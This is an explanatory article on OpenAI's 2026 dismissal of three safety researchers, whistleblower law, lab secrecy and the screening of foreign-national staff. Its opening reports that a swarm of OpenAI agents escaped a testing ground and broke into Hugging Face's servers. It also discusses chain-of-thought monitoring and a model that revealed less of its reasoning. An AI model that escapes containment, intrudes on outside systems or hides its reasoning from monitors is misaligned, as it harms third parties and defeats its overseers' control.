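Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or software can check those steps for signs of harmful plans. In a July 2025 paper, the three researchers and others described such checks as useful but fragile, because a company could build a model that does more of its thinking without writing it down.

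The work involved people outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable.

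On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, was more capable than earlier ones but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team came to believe that three safety researchers, whom the company later fired, had passed details of its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. The fullest widely circulated account is *Três pesquisadores de segurança da OpenAI demitidos por vazamento contestam versão* (Rockweew, 2026), a Portuguese summary of interviews the three gave The Wall Street Journal.

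In September the security team called the researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the Astra article. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to journalists.

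About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three together. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

Free Press Journal writes that the dismissals followed the arrest of the Saudi engineer accused of bugging a meeting room, but the FBI arrested him on 9 October, after the dismissals. OpenAI found the recorder around 30 September, after the phone inspections began, so the discovery can't have prompted them either.

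### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board committee that Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, joined in 2024. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not publicly described the information or the conduct.

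The table lists what is known of the accusation against each researcher. The answers come mainly from Korbak, Wang and Balesni in the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reported accusation | Answer | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communicated improperly with METR, by his account of what OpenAI told him | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | What he shared, and which rule it broke |
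| Balesni | Gave Greenblatt design details | He removed sensitive details and checked with his managers | Whether what remained was confidential |
| Wang | Repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked IT to end her access, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | What OpenAI objected to, since it says the access itself was not the problem |

Public accounts of OpenAI's position also don't quite match. Korbak says the company told him orally that he was losing his job over METR, but OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Rockweew reports that OpenAI, which doesn't approve Signal for company business, said Signal was not the reason for the dismissals. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026)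 reports that it said Signal was not the sole reason, which implies it was one of them. It is also unclear what was allegedly leaked. Most accounts mention model design, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, says Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned OpenAI's infrastructure.

A company can have good reasons to say little about a dismissal, since a detailed accusation might repeat the secret or lead to a defamation suit. But OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies", and it could publish those policies without revealing what anyone shared. It could also have told the researchers privately, in writing, what it thought they had leaked, but they say it never did.

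The researchers deny being the source of the Astra article and say the article damaged their own work on limits that several companies would accept. They don't deny talking to outsiders, so the dispute is largely about what they were allowed to say. In their letter, they concede that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. That makes an honest misunderstanding plausible, though a real breach is also possible.

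Balesni goes further and believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Nobody has produced evidence of that motive. The letter mentions a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees signed, so holding inconvenient views can't by itself explain why the company picked these three. They had unusually extensive contact with outside safety groups. OpenAI may have punished them for that contact, or it may have given them more chances to break a rule.

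### Has the case silenced anyone?

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues warn that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also ask it to keep its 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have.

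Korbak later told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders or to raise safety concerns internally. As a dismissed employee, he has an interest in defending himself, and few, if any, current staff have publicly confirmed his claim. But colleagues could be afraid even if OpenAI had excellent reasons to dismiss him, because those who don't know the reasons can't tell which of their own conversations are safe. Cautious researchers will then avoid even some conversations that the rules allow.

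OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Giving them the access it promised would ease the worry that it is using the dismissals to end such work. It would be weaker evidence that staff feel free to speak, since they could still be afraid to tell the assessors anything a manager had not approved.

Nobody has publicly named the investigators, so it is unknown whether former FBI or CIA officers took part.

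### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo that called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights and algorithmic secrets. He described what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

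By his account, several colleagues and some leaders found the memo helpful. A few weeks later, after a serious security incident, he sent it to board members, who pressed the executives about it. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He says someone there told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, The Information reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Silicon UK wrote that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear at the time what the two had allegedly leaked.

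Aschenbrenner says he sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures for comment. He says he checked it for sensitive material first and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says OpenAI told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned.

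OpenAI denies this. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the incident and said OpenAI had dealt with it and reported it to its board before he joined. He says the incident happened after his memo. If both mean the intrusion into the staff forum, which the board heard about in April 2023, one of them is wrong about the order.

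Aschenbrenner wanted much more secrecy, and has since argued that labs should secure their research against China, so his case doesn't fit a simple split between safety researchers who favour openness and security staff who oppose it. A security team needs people who will tell the board when security measures don't work. If his account of the warning is right, OpenAI punished an employee for doing that.

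The 2024 and 2026 cases are similar in that Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed or checked for sensitive details before sharing material with outside researchers, and that OpenAI's norms allowed it. No one has published the material in either case, so the public can't judge how sensitive it was. The two disputed cases suggest that more than two years after the first, OpenAI still had not settled what its safety staff could send to an outside expert, but they are too few to establish that the company punishes critics.

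### Why the same tools find spies and whistleblowers

Suppose a safety researcher believes her lab is hiding test results. She searches for reports from projects that aren't hers, saves copies and writes to someone outside on an encrypted app. A spy, or someone leaking product plans to a journalist, would do the same. Monitoring software records the searches and the copies but not her reasons. She may look more suspicious than the spy, because she has probably argued with her managers, which a trained spy would avoid.

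The three differ in who receives the information and why. To find that out, investigators usually have to read the messages or question the sender, so they learn who the whistleblower is even if they go on to clear her. A lab could adopt the government's ban on trying to detect protected disclosures, and require a lawyer from outside the security department to approve any search of messages to officials, directors or an employee's own lawyer.

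Secretive habits, such as using disappearing messages, are weak evidence that someone is a leaker. Korbak says that disappearing messages are routine security practice in the technology industry. If 90 per cent of leakers and 30 per cent of other staff use them, learning that one of 50 equally likely suspects does so would raise the probability that this person is the leaker from 2 per cent to about 6 per cent. The messages themselves would be more useful if they had been kept, and they might also clear an innocent sender. A company therefore has a fair reason to require approved, recorded channels for sensitive work, provided it supplies one that outside partners can use.

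### Where the law draws the line

American law protects some disclosures depending on who receives them, so it can protect one employee but not another who reveals the same document to someone else. The table shows the general legal position of a California lab employee who is worried about a danger from AI.

| Recipient | Protection |
|---|---|
| A manager or internal investigator | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the company is breaking the law, or if SB 53 applies |
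| State attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, on the same conditions; also immunity under trade-secret law for confidential reports of suspected crimes and other violations |
| The employee's own lawyer | The same trade-secret immunity |
| An outside safety organisation | Generally none |
| A journalist | Generally none |
| A foreign intelligence service | None, and probably a crime |

The trade-secret immunity comes from the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It protects employees from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover reports about dangers that break no law. The company can also still dismiss the employee, unless a separate law against retaliation forbids it.

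California's general whistleblower law protects employees from retaliation only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken the law. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, while many of the AI risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

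SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, closed part of the gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of SB 53 itself, and they may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if no law forbids it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly update their directors on the reports it receives.

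If SB 53 had existed in 2023, it might have helped Aschenbrenner. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights. An employee working on safety who told the board that the company was ignoring that part would be reporting a breach of the law. A general complaint that security was too weak would be harder to fit under the law.

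SB 53 probably gives the three researchers of 2026 much less protection. It covers reports to managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, the attorney general and federal authorities, but METR and Redwood Research are not among these. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock also said that this didn't settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers.

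Balesni had also objected inside the company to models that reveal less of their reasoning. For SB 53 to protect that objection, he would have to show that it described a specific enough danger, and a general loss of readable reasoning might not qualify. If he could also show that the objection contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

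U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report dangers from AI or violations of law to officials, to Congress or inside the company. It expressly covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. The bill went to committee and had not reached a floor vote by the end of 2025. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Even if it passes in that form, it would not protect a researcher who consults an outside safety group without permission.

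Bullock's position has a sound basis. If any self-described safety group could lawfully receive a lab's secrets, a foreign service would have an obvious reason to set one up. Officials have duties of confidentiality, and a private group may have poor security. But an official may lack the expertise to judge a warning about a model's architecture. The 2024 letter suggested a middle course, in which companies would let staff report anonymously to an independent organisation with the relevant expertise, as well as to the board and regulators.

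### The quarrel over compartments at Los Alamos

The best-known argument over how much compartmentalization hinders research took place during the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in his memoirs that "Compartmentalization of knowledge, to me, was the very heart of security." He thought it also kept scientists from drifting into problems outside their assigned work.

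Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, wanted its scientists to discuss the whole problem of building the bomb. He set up a regular colloquium where scientific staff could hear about progress and difficulties across the laboratory. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, disliked the colloquium but accepted it. In return, the laboratory sat behind a fence on a remote plateau, censors read the mail, and staff needed permission to travel. Groves restricted contact with the project's other sites much more tightly than discussion inside the laboratory.

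Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about six weeks, partly because of those outer limits. Groves had objected to Oppenheimer discussing the work with the head of the Chicago laboratory. Condon told Oppenheimer that the policy meant working with "three hands tied behind your back".

The physicist Richard Feynman later described a more dangerous effect of secrecy at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Workers there did not know what the material was for. Officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed that the plant was storing uranium solutions in a way that could have become deadly. Los Alamos had to insist that the plant's staff learn enough physics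 to handle the material safely.

Feynman also told of a group of young technicians who ran calculations at Los Alamos without knowing their purpose. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what the work was for, they finished nine in three months, nine times the rate. Feynman liked good stories and may have embellished this one. The group also improved its methods at the same time, so the secrecy can't account for the whole difference. But the technicians came up with some of the improvements themselves, and they had little reason to look for them while the numbers meant nothing to them.

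Groves's defenders can point to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Open discussion probably let him learn more than his work required, but he worked on implosion, the method that made that bomb possible, so he would have learned the most valuable secret even under a strict need-to-know rule. Better vetting might have stopped him, since he had been a communist in Germany before he fled to Britain.

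### What compartments cost a lab

Splitting up a research group prevents many conversations. A group of 100 researchers has 4,950 pairs who could compare notes. If a lab divides them into five tents of 20, only 950 pairs, about a fifth, can still talk about their work. Most of the lost conversations would have been useless, but nobody can say beforehand which ones would have led a researcher to spot a colleague's mistake or avoid repeating a failed experiment.

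Tighter security is a particular problem for safety work, which cuts across projects. Korbak helped look for the cause of the drop in readable reasoning in Astra-class models, which he could hardly have done without knowing how OpenAI built them. A lab that keeps such information from its safety staff will learn about these problems later, much as Oak Ridge did.

Research on secrecy in other fields supports the general worry. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, but they also reduced the number of later inventions that built on the secret ones, and the affected companies moved their patenting into other fields. The wartime orders were broader than a tent, which hides a method from some colleagues for perhaps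 a year, because they hid inventions from everyone outside the companies.

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani tested something closer to the choice a lab faces in a programming contest on a computational biology problem. They randomly assigned some entrants to see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, and others to see them only at the end. Entrants who could share throughout reached better solutions with less effort, but they concentrated on fewer approaches than the others did. Compartmentalizing research might therefore help a lab early on, when it wants several teams to attack a problem independently, and do more damage once one approach has clearly won.

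Evidence from the labs is thin. The complaint that OpenAI's early tents gave people "everything or nothing" came from one anonymous source. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in 2023 that only a limited number of employees knew about each of the company's "compute multipliers", its methods for training models more efficiently. Anthropic has since released several of the world's strongest models, so a lab can evidently use compartments and still progress quickly. No one knows how fast it would have progressed without them, and no lab has published a comparison of teams working under different rules. A lab could make one by changing the tents of randomly chosen teams before the rest, then comparing how often the two groups duplicate experiments and how long they take to find faults.

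### More openness behind a stronger wall

Los Alamos is also the best argument that strict security can help researchers talk. Groves would hardly have tolerated the colloquium in an ordinary university building. Because the site itself was secured, Oppenheimer could let physicists in one division hear about the problems of another. A modern lab can likewise let more staff know about each project if it trusts its vetting, offices and networks, but it has reason to keep meetings small if it fears its meeting rooms are bugged.

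The argument that a lab can tighten security without closing down discussion is strongest for model weights, because caps on outgoing data and approval by two people barely restrict what researchers say to each other. The argument is weaker for training methods, but a lab can limit the damage by restricting only its few most valuable methods to approved staff and lifting each restriction once competitors have published something similar.

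Labs could also give outside assessors access within their security controls. If OpenAI had vetted METR's staff and given them a supervised room, approved accounts and a written list of permitted subjects, Korbak would not have had to guess what he could tell them, and OpenAI would have had a record to check if it suspected a leak. Korbak and colleagues call for a similar approach, with clear rules and close, trusting work with outside groups.

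Assessors who accept those terms give up some freedom to publish. Rockweew writes that after METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, the company removed nearly half of the final report. Some of that material could presumably have helped an attacker. But if a company alone decides what to remove, readers can't tell whether the missing material was a security risk or an embarrassment to the company. An independent reviewer with access to the full text could check the cuts without making the removed material public.

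Manhattan Project scientists likewise could argue about the bomb among themselves, but secrecy rules kept them from appealing to the public. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition urging President Truman to consider his moral responsibilities before using the bomb. The petition went up through the Army, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

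## What does this mean for researchers who are foreign nationals?

Leo Szilard, who organised that petition, came from Hungary, and General Groves never trusted him. In 1942 Groves drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War refused to sign it. By then Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the bomb programme. Frontier labs have a similar problem, because many of their best researchers are foreign nationals or have family under a government that wants the labs' secrets.

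### How many researchers come from abroad?

The best current figures come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. They traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a highly selective AI conference, from their first degree to their current employer.

| Share of leading AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
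|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |

Only 13 per cent of the 2025 group took their first degree in the United States, so American employers still rely heavily on people who studied in China. Among researchers working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, from the 38 per cent reported in the 2022 edition to about 42 per cent.

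Researchers filled in the career histories themselves when they submitted papers, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). The 2022 sample was also much smaller, so a change of a few points may mean little. Most NeurIPS authors don't work at frontier labs, which publish less and less of their best work.

Figures for the labs themselves are incomplete. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Judging by a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China. Both figures appear in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article by Ma. The two labs may differ less than these figures do, because one figure counts degrees among a large number of contributors and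 the other describes a few dozen star recruits.

None of the leading labs appears to publish the citizenship of its staff. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens and that some were Chinese nationals, according to the Washington Post report excerpted on Slashdot.

International students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees and nearly 60 per cent of AI-related PhDs in the United States over the past decade, according to NSPC Batten (2026). The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) puts non-citizens at nearly half of AI-relevant PhD graduates. The two probably define AI-related subjects differently, but on either figure a lab that hired only citizens would exclude about half of new AI PhD graduates from American universities.

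### Do they stay?

Most Chinese AI researchers who move to the United States stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 leading researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. An older Georgetown University study, described in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, found that through 2018 nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

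Fewer foreign researchers are coming to the United States. Ma and Yang think this is partly because China's AI industry now offers good jobs and partly because the United States has tightened its visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in the sciences. In 2022 there were 46 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained one in China, and by 2025 the ratio had fallen to 30 to one. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which labs commonly use to hire foreign engineers.

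NSPC Batten also repeats a claim that 72 per cent of Chinese-educated AI researchers work at American institutions after they graduate. That can't be true of the people in the Carnegie study, 69 per cent of whom work in China. The figure may apply to an older group, or only to those who went to American graduate schools.

The ten who went back also matter to a lab's security team. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use. Sheehan and Zhuang don't suggest that he stole anything. A researcher who goes home takes years of training with them, which no insider-risk programme can prevent.

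### Birthplace, citizenship and visa status

"Chinese researcher" can refer to a person's citizenship or to where they studied. Ma and Yang count people by the country of their first degree, so a Chinese citizen whose first degree is from MIT counts as American. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Jing Li, a core member of the teams behind two OpenAI products, who studied physics at Peking University before taking a PhD at MIT. A count based on her last degree would miss her Chinese education, and neither method would show her citizenship.

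A green card lets a foreign national live in the United States permanently, while an H-1B visa is temporary and depends on an employer. China doesn't recognise dual nationality and generally treats people who settle abroad and take another citizenship as having lost their Chinese nationality.

| Person | Chinese law claims their help with intelligence work | US law bans employers from rejecting them over citizenship status | US export rules treat them as foreign |
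|---|---|---|---|
| Born in China, now a US citizen | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Yes | Usually | No |
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, as Chinese |
| Born in China, now a Canadian citizen on a US work visa | No | Mostly not | Yes, as Canadian |

All four may have parents in Shanghai, so a rule based on citizenship would miss some of the people a foreign government could pressure. A rule based on birthplace would cover many people who have no close relatives left in the country where they were born.

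### The case for treating nationality as a risk

A government can threaten a researcher's parents far more easily if they live under its rule. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to make a former official living in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father over from China to put pressure on him. The same method might make an engineer copy a file, though the organisers in this case had no interest in technology.

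Chinese intelligence officers have also chosen targets by origin. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, bought background reports on eight people for an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. All eight were naturalised US citizens born in China or Taiwan who worked in science or technology, or had recently retired from such work. A jury convicted Ji in 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent. If a foreign service concentrates on people with ties to its own country, security teams have a reason to think about those people too.

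Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited the law in a June 2026 letter about Chinese scientists at American government laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). They read it as requiring Chinese citizens to help the intelligence services when called upon.

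Lawyers disagree about how far that duty reaches a citizen living abroad, but the answer may not matter much in practice. A government willing to threaten a researcher's family can do so without a statute, and without that kind of leverage it would struggle to enforce one in San Francisco. The law is good evidence of what the Chinese state thinks it is entitled to demand, but it doesn't show how often the state makes such demands of AI researchers.

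Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security, has made some of the most alarming claims on that point. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed lab researchers and former intelligence and special-forces personnel, mostly unnamed. The Harrises argue that Chinese authorities press some Chinese citizens in the United States to report what they learn. In one of their stories, a power cut in Berkeley panicked Chinese students who feared missing a check-in with their handlers.

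If that happens to lab employees, it is a serious danger. But the story concerns students and comes from an unnamed source. The Harrises gave no count of lab employees under such pressure and nothing an outsider could check. Coercion was rare among the American spies in Herbig's study, but foreigners are more exposed to it.

Former government officers may find the argument especially natural because almost all their old colleagues were citizens. They have had less practice telling worrying foreign ties from ordinary ones in a workforce where such ties are common.

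### What data on known spies can show

Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours immigration, published the broadest count in 2021. He identified 1,485 people who had spied or committed related crimes on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 (60 per cent) were foreign-born, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin. In an average year, about one immigrant in 2.2 million was identified as a spy, compared with one native-born American in 13.1 million.

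So immigrants were about six times as likely to appear in his data, which is evidence against the view that origin is irrelevant to an employer. But his "related crimes" include illegal exports, which probably explains why Mexico was among the most common countries of birth. Companies were the victims in only about 16 per cent of cases. He also compared spies with the whole population, most of whom have no access to secrets worth stealing. Among engineers with access to valuable technology, the ratio could be higher or lower than six.

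Herbig's study of 209 spies can't show whether foreign nationals pose a greater risk, because it includes only Americans. It confirms that citizens spy, as Ames and Hanssen did. But almost everyone with access to government secrets is a citizen, so most people who steal them will be citizens, whatever the risk from foreign nationals.

Any count of known spies also depends on whom investigators look at. Andrew Kim, a legal scholar, studied people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2015. From 2009 onwards, just over half of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About one in five defendants with Asian names were not convicted of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the share for defendants with Western names. That suggests prosecutors brought weaker cases against Asian defendants. If investigators look harder at Chinese engineers, they will catch more of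 the thieves among them and fewer of those elsewhere, and the figures will seem to justify the extra attention.

There have been too few cases at technology companies to show whether foreign nationals pose a greater risk. Linwei Ding is a Chinese national and Abdulrahman Alfozan is a Saudi national, but no court has found that either man worked for a government. Prosecutors have proved that in only one case, at Twitter, and the man they convicted was an American citizen.

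### How much does origin help an investigator?

In the imaginary lab of 5,000 employees and five spies from the discussion of screening, suppose that 2,000 employees are foreign-born and that each is, by Nowrasteh's ratio, six times as likely to be a spy as a native-born colleague. Four of the five spies would then be foreign-born. A rule that flagged every foreign-born employee would catch those four, miss the fifth and flag 1,996 honest people.

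Screening by birthplace would catch 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flag 40 per cent of honest staff, whereas the earlier screen caught 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 2 per cent. Even if all five spies were foreign-born, 1,995 of the 2,000 people under suspicion would be innocent.

Few people in the debate would use nationality alone, though, and a defender could say that it should count as one factor among many. On these numbers, it roughly doubles the probability that a given employee is a spy, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. That is useful information, but an unexplained upload to a personal account the week before a resignation would be much stronger evidence. Nationality is most useful once an investigator has other evidence and needs to know who might be putting pressure on the person and how.

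Suspicion also harms security. A researcher whose parents have been visited by the police needs to tell someone, but is unlikely to do so if it will probably mean losing access, a job and then a visa. The FBI's best-known success against Chinese industrial espionage depended on help from a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation, whom Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer, was cultivating. Belgian police arrested Xu when he travelled to meet the engineer. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and he received a twenty-year sentence.

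Security restrictions can also drive away talent. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that restrictions on educational cooperation with China weaken the American talent system more than they harm China. The classic example of such a loss is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The US government took away his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme.

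In a milder case, the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025 after less than a year and joined Google DeepMind. He wrote that the company's public statements about China were about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving. He thought most of his colleagues disagreed with those statements, so he wasn't complaining about how they treated him. His move to an American competitor hurt Anthropic but not the United States.

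### What the China Initiative did

From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, whose aims included prosecuting trade-secret theft and finding researchers who passed technology to China. No private lab has the same powers, but the results show what can happen when investigators start from a country and look for cases.

Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the cases in December 2021. They found that 88 per cent of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter of defendants had been convicted by then. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The conviction rate was low partly because many defendants were in China, where American police couldn't arrest them. The initiative also had successes, and the department counted the prosecution of Xu among them.

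The cases against academics were the least successful. Prosecutors mostly accused them of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on official forms, and rarely of stealing anything. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after a jury had failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, a year after his arrest. They did win a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, for lying about his work for a Chinese university. He served two days in prison and six months of home confinement.

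Matthew Olsen, who led the Justice Department's national security work, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found no sign that prosecutors acted from bias, but he thought that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues measured the effect on scientists by surveying 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

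| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Didn't feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Had thought about leaving the country | 61% |
| Were afraid of conducting research | 42% |
| Wanted to avoid federal grants, among those who had held one | 45% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology | 89% |

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, helped with the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer it. The shares could therefore be too high for Chinese American faculty as a whole. In a separate 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government.

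Xie and colleagues also tracked where scientists moved, using the affiliations printed on millions of research papers. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States each year rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and it rose faster after the initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from about half in 2010.

The initiative can't account for all of that. Departures were already rising before 2018, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic came in the middle of the period. The AI researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed mostly stayed through the same years, perhaps because their field paid so well. The survey and the migration figures make it likely that the initiative drove some scientists away, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

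The survey's findings may be more worrying for a lab than the departures. Most respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Frightened employees would presumably fear a lab's security questionnaire too, and disclose as little as they could.

### What may an American employer do?

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers from refusing to hire people, or firing them, because of their citizenship status. This ban protects only US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, so it doesn't cover people on H-1B or other temporary visas. Permanent residents lose the protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens about five years after they get a green card. The ban applies to hiring and firing, so it doesn't clearly prevent a lab from keeping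 a permanent resident off a particular project.

Employers may discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. This lets OpenAI ask for citizens in jobs that need a security clearance. An employer may also prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen.

Visa holders have other protection under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin, whatever a person's immigration status. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that a preference for citizens doesn't by itself violate Title VII, but does if the employer uses it as a pretext for excluding people of a particular national origin. A lab that banned Chinese nationals but accepted Canadians on the same visa would risk a lawsuit.

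Title VII has a narrow national-security exception. It applies when a federal statute or executive order sets up a security programme for the job and the person hasn't met its requirements. A lab can't use the exception just because it believes its model weights matter to national security.

A much older civil rights law, Section 1981, guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts. Several federal courts have let non-citizens use it to sue private employers over citizenship discrimination. Employers may still generally decline to sponsor visas, so a lab that wants fewer foreign staff can lawfully reduce their number that way, but it would lose many of the best candidates.

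### Do export rules cover model weights?

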